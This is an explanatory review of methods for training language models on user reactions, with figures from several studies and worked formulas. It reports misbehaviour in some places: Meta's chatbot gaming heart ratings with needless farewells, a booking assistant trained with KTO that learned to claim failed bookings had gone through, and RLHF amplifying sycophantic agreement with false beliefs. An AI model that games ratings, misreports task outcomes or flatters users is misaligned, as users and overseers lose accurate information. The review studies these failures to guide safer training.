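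One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect and said that was all they needed. The classifier correctly interpreted this as approval, with 0.99 confidence. Across these runs, about 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The share of tasks the 1.7-billion-parameter models solved fell from 23% to 4% on the exam tasks and from 25% to 2% on the airline tasks.

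The larger models' overall score fell from 23% to 13% even when the true outcome determined which lessons they trained on. They improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but dropped from 11% to 6% on retail and from 32% to 10% on telecom. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, which small models solve more often, so training on successes may have strengthened what the models already did best at the expense of other tasks. The retail drop is within the noise of a small exam, but telecom scores fell in all six runs that used the true outcome, including the smaller model's. Kongsilp did not run an untrained comparison or test whether replaying a balanced mix of old lessons would have prevented the declines.

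### Failed lessons and final scores

Among the 97 WebShop runs that learned at least one lesson in their first 14 days, the rank correlation between a run's share of failed lessons and its day-14 score was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The correlation weakened to −0.61 when the runs judged by the true outcome were left out, all of which had high scores and no failed lessons.

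The correlation is partly circular. A collapsed model produces almost nothing but failures, so any further attempts the judge accepts will be failures too. The share of failed lessons is therefore a result of the collapse as well as a possible cause. Most of the correlation also comes from differences between judges. Among runs where the model judged itself, the share of failures was only weakly related to the final score.

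The first night gives better evidence, because all models started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a frozen classifier, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or above. The classifiers accepted no more than six attempts on the first night, so a single failure could make up most of the training. But Kongsilp did not randomly assign which runs learned from failed attempts, so those runs may have differed in other ways.

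These findings come from one preprint by a single author, whose employer funded the work. Every user was simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the simulated users for WebShop. Most conditions had three to five runs. Larger models may judge their own work better, and a skill subtler than pressing a button might not collapse after a few bad examples.

### Labels from real conversations

Several teams have extracted labels from real users' reactions and trained larger models on those labels. Most trained for only one round, which is too few to show a decline like the one in Kongsilp's runs.

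*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. GPT-4 found at least one sign in about 12.8% of them. Human experts then labelled 50 conversations. They agreed with 73% of GPT-4's satisfied labels and 83% of its dissatisfied labels, but GPT-4 found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages. A developer who accepted every answer with a satisfied label would therefore base more than a quarter of the accepted examples on a misreading, not counting those where the user was pleased with a wrong answer. Kongsilp's loafers customer showed two of the nine signs of satisfaction by thanking the model and ending the conversation on a positive note.

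Shi and colleagues reduced this risk by building their training examples mainly from complaints. They paired the answer that drew the complaint with a better one, which GPT-4 wrote from a summary of what the user wanted. A mislabelled complaint then does less harm, since the better answer may still be good. Training on these pairs raised the score of Microsoft's Phi 3 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that GPT-4 judges, from 24.3% to 34.9%. Much of the gain probably came from GPT-4's writing, because training on GPT-4's answers to prompts from a standard dataset, with no user feedback, raised the score to 32.5%. When the three models in the study wrote both answers themselves, the pairs based on user feedback beat the standard dataset by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

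In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed the labelling model to choose "neutral" unless it had strong evidence for another label, and left the neutral cases out of training. They did so because a model had classified 82% of a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat as neutral, 17% as negative and only 1% as positive. To get enough positive examples, they also counted as positive those messages in which the user engaged with the answer, for instance by asking a related question, and some neutral messages close to praise in the same conversation. Because open praise is so rare, most of their positive labels probably depend on such inferences. Kongsilp's first classifier, which treated thanks for the effort as full praise, was trained on this dataset.

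The final dataset had about 186,000 examples. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues used the labelling model to find such complaints and corrected for the 572 it found. With this correction, the reward model trained on the dataset preferred a justified refusal in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. But when a request was harmless, it preferred the helpful answer in only 72% of cases, down from 97%. The correction still helped on balance, but a developer who measured only refusals would have missed the decline on harmless requests.

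Abstaining also made this reward model more accurate at choosing between two answers. On one benchmark, it was right about 78% of the time overall and 87% of the time on the half of the cases in which the two scores differed most. Peng and colleagues also used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, whose average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. An existing reward model trained on conventional preference data raised the average to 60.4.

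Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without a separate decision about each reaction. They computed how likely the model was to write each token of its answer, then computed it again with the user's follow-up message in view. For token $y_i$, the training signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

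where $x$ is the conversation up to the answer, $y_{<i}$ the earlier tokens of the answer and $o$ the follow-up. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the words after "yes" become less likely in hindsight, and training discourages them. An unrelated follow-up should barely change the probabilities, so in effect the method abstains by degrees.

Training on about 50,000 exchanges from WildChat raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on that benchmark but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding prompts. The judge is again the model itself, given the user's words, as in the Kongsilp runs that declined over a year.

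In some products, the label comes from users' own work. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model on what programmers at Tencent Cloud left in their files. When the model suggests code at the cursor, the system records the text on either side. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, the system takes the code now between those two pieces of text as the example to imitate. A second model trims this code to what the programmer needed at that moment, and further checks filter out bad examples. Even when the programmer deletes a suggestion, the code that replaces it can become a positive example.

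The share of suggestions programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. This is the best evidence from a live product, but Dong and colleagues go too far in calling the final code verified, because a programmer can move to another file and leave a bug behind. Acceptance is also a user reaction, and cutting the examples to a length people can check in seconds may have made suggestions easier to accept whether or not they were more correct.

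### Setting the abstention threshold

Even a low false-accept rate can add many failures to the training data when the model fails often. In an invented example, a model attempts 30 tasks and succeeds at 6. The judge accepts half of the successes, which gives 3 correct training examples. If it also accepts 5% of the 24 failures, it adds 1.2 incorrect examples on average, which make up 29% of the training data. With a false-accept rate of 1%, the share is 7%.

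In general, if the model succeeds at a share $s$ of its tasks and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the successes and $f$ of the failures, then

$$\text{share of failed lessons} = \frac{(1-s)f}{(1-s)f + sa}$$

The danger is greatest early on. With the same judge and a 5% false-accept rate, if the model had improved to 18 successes out of 30, only 6% of the training examples would be failures. By the same formula, a stricter threshold gives cleaner data only if it cuts false accepts by a larger proportion than correct ones. If the judge accepted only 12% of successes, about as few as Kongsilp's third classifier, even a 1% false-accept rate would make 25% of the training examples failures.

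The false-accept rate also depends on the labels it is measured against and on the type of task. Kongsilp used labels from Qwen3-32B, which misread about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic test reactions it had written itself. When Kongsilp retrained the second classifier without one type of task and tested it on that type, the classifier accepted between 0.5% and 8.1% of the rejections. It accepted the most on booking and ordering tasks.

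The following procedure draws on this arithmetic and on Kongsilp's failures, but it is a proposal, not a tested recipe.

1. Collect a sample of answers with users' reactions and have someone check whether each answer was actually right. Sort the sample by task type, and include polite give-ups, sarcasm and grudging acceptance.
2. Set aside tasks whose results users cannot see. No threshold helps there, so accept answers only after an independent check.
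3. Choose the largest acceptable share of failed lessons, $t$. The false-accept rate must then satisfy

$$f \le a \cdot \frac{t}{1-t} \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}$$

   In the invented example, a limit of 5% failed lessons requires a false-accept rate of at most about 0.7%.

4. Run the classifier on the sample at a range of thresholds and record $a$ and $f$ for each. Choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit for every task type, because it keeps the most correct lessons. If none does for some type, abstain on all reactions of that type.
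5. Confirm the rate on new failures. If the classifier accepts none out of 300, the true rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 0.7% takes about 430.
6. Have a person check every accepted example in the first rounds. Waiting for more lessons before training is not enough. When Kongsilp did so with the second classifier, and also gave each lesson equal weight, two of five runs still collapsed.
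7. Repeat the measurement after each update, since the model's success rate and users' reactions change. Track the number of accepted examples as well as the share of failures. If the number drops to a handful a day, add independently checked successes instead of lowering the threshold.

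## Updating the model from the chosen examples

Once the developer has sorted answers into accepted and rejected, the simplest way to update the model is supervised fine-tuning on the accepted ones. This ignores the rejected answers, which are the larger group in many chat logs. Other methods learn from both, and the choice among them depends mainly on what kind of feedback users give. A company that has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on single answers can train on them directly with a method called KTO. With hundreds of thousands of ratings, it can train a reward model to score new answers and combine that score with others for helpfulness and safety. If users write back, the model can also learn from what they say was wrong.

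### Training directly on thumbs

The best-known method that works without a reward model is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$ to the same request, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

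where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, compared with the reference model. DPO cannot use the tenant's thumbs-down on "two weeks" by itself, because there is no second answer to her question.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores an answer against a reference point instead of a second answer. The method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, is named after the two psychologists who proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. In their experiments with gambles, the median person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. KTO likewise lets the developer give good and bad answers different weights.

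The calculation starts with how much more likely training has made the rated answer:

$$h(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The baseline $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the new model from the reference model, which is the average of $h$ over the new model's own answers. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, describes this as an average over all the prompts in the dataset. KTO then assigns the answer a value:

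$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the user liked } y \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h(x,y))\big) & \text{if the user disliked } y \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much liked (desirable) and disliked (undesirable) answers count. In the form that *MR-Align* (2025) uses to train models for factual accuracy, the loss over $N$ rated answers is

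$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,y)} \big(\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big)$$

where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label.

In an invented example, β is 0.1, both weights are 1 and the baseline is 0.5. The answer's log-ratio $h$ is 2, so the new model is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give it.

| Step | If the user liked it | If the user disliked it |
|---|---|---|
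| Distance from the baseline | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 |
| Multiplied by β | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Value, after applying σ | 0.537 | 0.463 |
| Loss, 1 minus the value | 0.463 | 0.537 |

An answer at the baseline would have a loss of 0.5 under either label. The liked answer is above the baseline, so its loss is lower. The disliked answer has become more likely when it should have become less likely, so its loss is higher. Training raises the liked answer's log-ratio and lowers the disliked answer's. With the baseline held fixed, changing either log-ratio by 0.1 has about the same effect on the loss, roughly 0.0025.

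This force fades as an answer moves away from the baseline in either direction. A liked answer that has become much more likely stops influencing training. So does a disliked answer that has become much more likely despite its label, perhaps because users liked many similar ones. This limits the harm from an accidental thumbs-down, but a well-established error also gets little correction. The force fades sooner with a larger β. At a distance of 10 from the baseline, it is over 400 times weaker with β = 1 than with β = 0.1.

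The weights can compensate for an imbalance in the labels. If a company has 3,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, setting $\lambda_U$ to 3 gives the two groups equal total weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. But the weights can't correct wrong labels or make up for topics that people rarely rate.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO by splitting each DPO pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. In models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better, both on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and according to human and GPT-4 judges. This test was favourable because every request came with both a good and a bad answer. With real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, hard requests may have mostly bad answers and easy ones mostly good. Ethayarajh and colleagues say, however, that KTO's success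 did not depend on data from preference pairs.

KTO suits a company that has many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but little other feedback. It doesn't need a second answer for comparison or a reward model, so wrong labels affect the weights directly, with no intermediate score to inspect first. Williams and colleagues used repeated rounds of KTO to train a booking assistant, which learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through.

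### Predicting hearts at Meta

Meta's work with heart emojis shows how a reward model performs in a live product. To train a model that predicts hearts, Han and colleagues took a million chatbot messages and labelled each one 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. A random sample of that size would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they added more messages with hearts until these made up 10% of the examples. They replaced the output layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with one that gives the probability $p$ of a heart, and trained the model with the loss $-\log p$ for messages with a heart and $-\log(1-p)$ for the rest.

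A user who doesn't heart or copy an answer doesn't necessarily dislike it, so a correct tax calculation may get a low score. Han and colleagues found that the model was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers.

It did predict hearts well. In 5,000 later conversations, it had an 85% chance of scoring a random message with a heart above a random one without. Han and colleagues also used it to score the answers of ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's live tests. The researchers suggest blocking any release that lowers the score. But Meta had not trained those ten versions to raise this score, so the correlation might weaken once it did.

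#### Mixing the scores

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with three reward models, one each for hearts, helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness and safety models had learned from annotators' choices between pairs of answers. For each prompt, the Llama model wrote four answers, a reward model picked the best one and training made that answer more likely. A KL penalty limited the drift from the starting model.

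Each reward model had its own prompts: instructions and reasoning problems for helpfulness, attempts to provoke unsafe answers for safety, and messages from real users for hearts. The helpfulness model did not score answers to the heart prompts, so a cheerful but unhelpful answer could score highest on them. The three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight on hearts.

| Version | Weights (helpfulness, safety, hearts) | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers | Wrongful refusals | Messages with "bye" |
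|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

#### The live test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The percentages look large because hearts are rare. The baseline received about 1,000 per million messages, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The aggressive version's gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's gain is less certain (p = 0.034), because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one user may leave many hearts.

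The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users already left the most hearts. Answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Han and colleagues conclude that the training mainly affected the chatbot's personality. They do not report whether users of the new versions came back more often, although they chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention.

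#### "Bye! Sending love!"

At the highest weight, the chatbot began saying goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times, it ended every reply with a farewell. In another example, one of the trained versions answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart as the average message. The chatbot had learned to imitate the endings of good conversations, which is a way of gaming the ratings.

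The moderate version's lower weight seems to have made the problem milder without removing it. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes in this version and consider it a healthy balance, but the share of its messages containing "bye" nearly tripled, and both trained versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

They also say that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, which is too favorable a description, since the share of unsafe answers rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the reward model's scale has no natural unit, but Han and colleagues themselves describe a trade-off between helpfulness and hearts. As a remedy, they propose rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, so that a goodbye would count only where it made sense, but they did not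 test this.

#### Can single ratings replace pairs?

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without pairs. They took a public set of annotators' preferences and discarded one answer from each pair, leaving single answers labelled good or bad. The reward model they trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at choosing between answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. Because the labels still came from annotators who had seen both answers, the experiment does not measure the accuracy lost to careless or unrepresentative clicks.

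A separate reward model suits a company with many ratings and other goals to protect. Developers can test the reward model before using it, for example by checking how it scores justified refusals, and can change its weight if something goes wrong. But each change takes a lot of computing. One of Meta's training runs used 256 H100 chips for one to two days. A reward based on ratings also tends to favour agreement with the user, even when the user is wrong.

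### Learning from the user's next message

A reply such as "My lease says two months" can also train the model directly. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat and found that about 26.5% repeated or refined a request and gave some feedback. These messages averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests.

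Kleine Buening and colleagues use a method called self-distillation, in which each token's training signal is the change in its log-probability when the user's reply is added to the prompt. They include a note that the reply is a future user message that should guide the answer. Training then makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely, in proportion to the signal's size.

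In an invented version of the lease example, the chatbot writes "two weeks" and the tenant corrects it to two months. The probability of "two" is 0.70 with or without her message in the model's context, so its signal is 0. Adding her message lowers the probability of "weeks" from 0.60 to 0.03, so its signal is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3. Training then discourages "weeks" and leaves "two" alone, whereas KTO would lower the probability of the whole answer.

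The method uses a second set of probabilities for an existing answer, so it requires no new answers. It also depends on whether the model can interpret the correction.

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that this signal reflects what the user wants. They assume that users are exponentially more likely to send follow-up messages that bring them a higher reward, and that the model updates its answer by the rules of probability. The average signal for a whole answer then equals $r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$, where $r$ is the user's own unknown reward and $Z$ is a normalising term. They acknowledge that these assumptions are idealised. The argument also has a gap, because $Z$ depends on the answer. If an answer raised the user's reward by the same amount whatever they wrote next, $r$ and $\log Z$ would both rise by that amount and the signal would not change. The evidence for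 the method therefore has to come from experiments.

#### Results and checks on other skills

Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on about 14,000 selected WildChat conversations raised its scores on several benchmarks besides AlpacaEval. On IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, the share of prompts whose instructions it followed rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Its score rose from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard maths and coding prompts, from 13.7 to 16.2 on creative writing, and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a broad knowledge exam. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models gained at most 1.8 points on any of these benchmarks.

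Kleine Buening and colleagues then checked Qwen3 for unwanted effects on three further benchmarks, which cover common misconceptions, everyday reasoning and general knowledge. Its scores changed by less than the standard error. This suggests that a single training run causes little forgetting, though it doesn't show what would happen over many rounds.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether the method depended on careful selection. Their main experiment relied on an outside model, because it used conversations with feedback that Shi and colleagues had found with GPT-4. When they used randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, the AlpacaEval gain shrank from 2.6 to 1.4 points and the score on hard maths and coding prompts fell by 0.6, but the model kept most of its skills.

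Another check ruled out plain imitation of the logged answers as the source of the gains. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written those answers, and supervised fine-tuning on them cut the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, whereas self-distillation on the same conversations raised it. Because other models wrote the answers, the main results are not based on on-policy data. If a company trained a model on that model's own conversations, the data would more closely match what the model writes.

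Examples confirmed that the signal is usually close to zero when the follow-up is unrelated, such as a question about 27 times 4 after a request for an email. But it was occasionally slightly positive, as if moving on meant mild approval. So if the tenant gave up on her question and asked for a recipe, training could slightly reinforce "two weeks".

#### Adapting to one person

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained a model to match the preferences of a single simulated user, who wanted short, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted again. In a longer test, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones.

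These results show that the method can change a model's style quickly, but not that its answers stay correct. The same language model played the user and judged the answers, and its instructions were to ignore factual accuracy. The tests also included no hostile users or users who insisted on something false. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish good corrections from manipulative ones. If a user rejects a correct answer and the model switches to a wrong one, training will reinforce the error.

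#### Rewriting the answer instead

Jin and colleagues have the model rewrite its answer using the feedback in the user's message, then train it with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. This can teach the model a solution missing from its first answer, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues' version of self-distillation only adjusts tokens already in that answer. The rewrite may be worse than the original, so Jin and colleagues discard any that a reward model scores lower.

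During training, the prompt also includes a short summary of the user's tastes, called a persona. If one user keeps asking for statistics, the model can learn to provide them when the persona mentions this preference, instead of adding statistics for everyone.

To test the rewrites on reasoning, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out the faulty step in each of 10,000 wrong maths solutions without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users relied on human annotations of each step, so real users may find errors less reliably. Jin and colleagues' best AlpacaEval score, 77.9%, came from a different method, which used a reward model given the persona to select the best and worst of 64 answers.

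Their use of the real conversations also has a weakness. They did not want to train Llama on answers from GPT models, so they had Llama write new answers but kept the users' original messages. A complaint about a missing example might then follow a new answer that already contains one. A company that used its own logs would avoid this problem.

### Training on edits

Misra and colleagues compared ways of training on edits. Llama 3.1 8B acted as the writing assistant and a larger model acted as the user. Thorough users edited each draft to fit all their hidden preferences, while others made only some of the changes they wanted. After training, a thorough user edited 200 new drafts. The score was the number of word changes divided by the draft's length, so lower is better.

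Before training, the score (lower is better) was 0.95 for summaries and 0.51 for emails. Imitating the edited text worked well for summaries when the training edits came from thorough users (0.54) but hardly helped when they came from partial users (0.93). DPO, with the edit as the better answer and the draft as the worse one, gave the best or nearly the best email results (0.34 with either kind of user), but on summaries with thorough edits it scored 1.08, worse than no training. Models trained with DPO also tended to repeat text until they hit the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetition.

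Adding the two losses cut the summary scores to 0.21 with thorough edits and 0.36 with partial ones. One likely reason is that DPO rewards only the gap between two answers, so it can widen the gap while making both less likely. Imitation counteracts this by making the edited text more likely. On emails with partial edits, however, the combined loss scored 0.49, much worse than DPO alone.

Misra and colleagues also kept all the trained models and used an algorithm to choose among them based on how much the user edited each one's drafts. This avoided the worst failures, but did so only slightly better than the combined loss. Training on edits suits writing and coding tools, where people revise the output anyway.

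### Learning mostly from complaints

Wang and colleagues used a method called DRIFT to turn complaints into training pairs. They first trained the model on 491 conversations in which a user complained and then accepted a revised answer. In each training iteration after that, the current model wrote new answers for the pairs, and they applied DPO with β = 0.1 without checking that the new answers were better.

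When DPO trains on pairs of the model's own answers, the two answers become more alike as the model improves, leaving less difference to learn from. To avoid this, DRIFT keeps the old failure as the worse answer and updates only the better one. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal cannot vanish under this arrangement, but they have to assume that the new answer is better in a fixed share of pairs.

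On WildBench, the 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 52.5 in the fourth iteration, then fell to 51.2 in the fifth. Two alternatives left the model below its starting score after two iterations. Using praised answers as the preferred answer in each pair gave 37.9, and using pairs of the model's own answers gave 46.2. All these iterations used the same existing conversations, so they do not show how DRIFT would behave over several rounds of feedback from new users.

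The complaints may also have contributed little to the gain. When Wang and colleagues hid the complaint from the model while it wrote the new answer, the score after two iterations was 51.0, compared with 51.7 when the model could see it. They then ran DRIFT on a dataset where GPT-4 had rated the answers and no users were involved. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 59.3, compared with 58.4 with real complaints. In both datasets, other models had written the worse answers, so the model may have gained mainly from preferring its own newer answers to theirs. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by using ordinary WildChat answers as the worse answers.

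Some of the improvement also reflects longer answers. The smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 9 points, but by only 3 after a correction for length. Tests for harmful requests and toxic text showed little change.

DRIFT is worth trying when there are many complaints and better answers are hard to get, as long as someone checks a sample of the new answers. The costs in the table are rough comparisons, except for the figures Meta reported.

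| Method | Data needed | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Good or bad labels on single answers | Low; no reward model or second answer | Wrong labels directly change the weights |
| Reward model mixed with others | Many ratings (a million labelled messages at Meta), plus annotators' comparisons for the other goals | High; several reward models, and 256 H100 chips for one to two days per run | Rating gaming, such as needless goodbyes |
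| Self-distillation | Conversations in which the user wrote back | Low to moderate; two sets of probabilities per answer | Learning from users who are mistaken or manipulative |
| Rewrites from feedback | Complaints or corrections, and past conversations for personas | Moderate; new answers and a reward model to filter them | Rewrites that satisfy the filter without fixing the problem |
| Edits | The draft and the user's final version | Low; no new answers | Partial edits, personal taste and unstable training |
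| DRIFT | Answers that drew complaints | Moderate; new answers in every iteration | New answers that repeat the error |

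## Correcting the reward that ratings give to agreement

Most of these methods make a model more likely to give the kind of answer that users rate highly. If users rate an answer higher because it agrees with them, the model learns to agree with them even when they are wrong.

### Do people prefer agreement?

The most direct evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which reported three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or sided with the forum. Study 2a (804 people) also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, while study 2b (801 people) varied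 whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In study 3, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

The table shows how many points the endorsing replies added to or took from each rating, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
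| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants preferred the replies that left them less willing to apologise, and they often called the chatbot that agreed with them "objective" or "fair". Neither a more neutral tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI reduced the effect on their judgment.

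These experiments compared endorsement with criticism. They had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as endorsement, so they don't show how users would rate a tactful correction. Some participants in study 3 may also have been right about their conflict. Participants gave their ratings after a single reply or conversation, before they could find out how the advice worked out.

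*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier work on factual beliefs by Sharma and colleagues (2023), which found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports that Sharma and colleagues also found that some kinds of sycophancy increased under RLHF, including praising a text more when the user said they liked it.

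### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out what training does with such a preference. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. If training finds the best possible balance between the reward and the KL penalty, it multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

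Here $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.) Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

$$P_{\text{new}}(A=1) - P_{\text{ref}}(A=1) = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Agreement with the false belief rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing answers have a larger average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ than corrections.

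In an invented example, 30% of the reference model's answers agree with a false claim, and every agreeing answer earns 1 more reward point than a correction. With β = 1, agreeing answers get $e^1$, or about 2.72, times the weight of corrections, so their share becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 2.72}{0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7} = 54\%$$

With β = 0.5, the weight is about 7.39 times as large and the share becomes 76%. Two rounds at β = 1 would have the same effect if the second round used the first round's model as its reference. The table also includes other values of β and a model that initially agrees only 1% of the time.

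| β | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

When training is light, meaning that β is large compared with the differences in reward, a simpler formula gives nearly the same result. If $p$ is the initial share of agreeing answers and $\Delta$ is their advantage in mean reward, the share changes by about

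$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

For β = 10 and an initial share of 30%, this gives a change of 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 / 10, or 2.1 percentage points. The direction of the change then depends only on which kind of answer has the higher mean reward.

A model that is confident of the right answer shifts less because the factor $p(1-p)$ is smaller. The factor is 0.21 when the model agrees 30% of the time but only about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. With strong enough training, even a very confident model comes to agree almost always, as in the last row of the table. Shapira and colleagues' claim that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification therefore holds only when training is weaker.

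### How raters create the gap

If raters prefer one answer to another 60% of the time, a reward model fits their choices best when its scores for the two answers differ by the log-odds, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair of one agreeing answer and one correction, then average them over all such pairs. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than corrections whenever this average is positive.

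Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when agreeing answers have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose, in another invented case, that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth gives dangerous advice and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the dangerous answers lose so heavily that the average log-odds of agreement winning is about −0.09, so agreeing answers have a slightly lower mean reward.

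Even so, training can increase agreement. With β = 1 and corrections scored at 0, agreeing answers that look harmless have a weight of 1.5, dangerous ones about 0.01, and corrections 1. If 30% of answers agreed before training, 37% would agree afterwards. Training would nearly eliminate the dangerous advice but make harmless-looking agreement more common. A developer who compared only mean scores would have expected agreement to fall.

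Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistaken belief. An annotator who rates a stranger's conversation may recognise the stranger's mistake, but a user who rates their own conversation still believes what they just wrote. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the requests also rate the answers. They haven't tested this, but users who press a thumbs-up button are always rating answers to their own requests. The derivation assumes comparisons between answers, but a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could learn the same bias, because it too learns which answers please the person asking.

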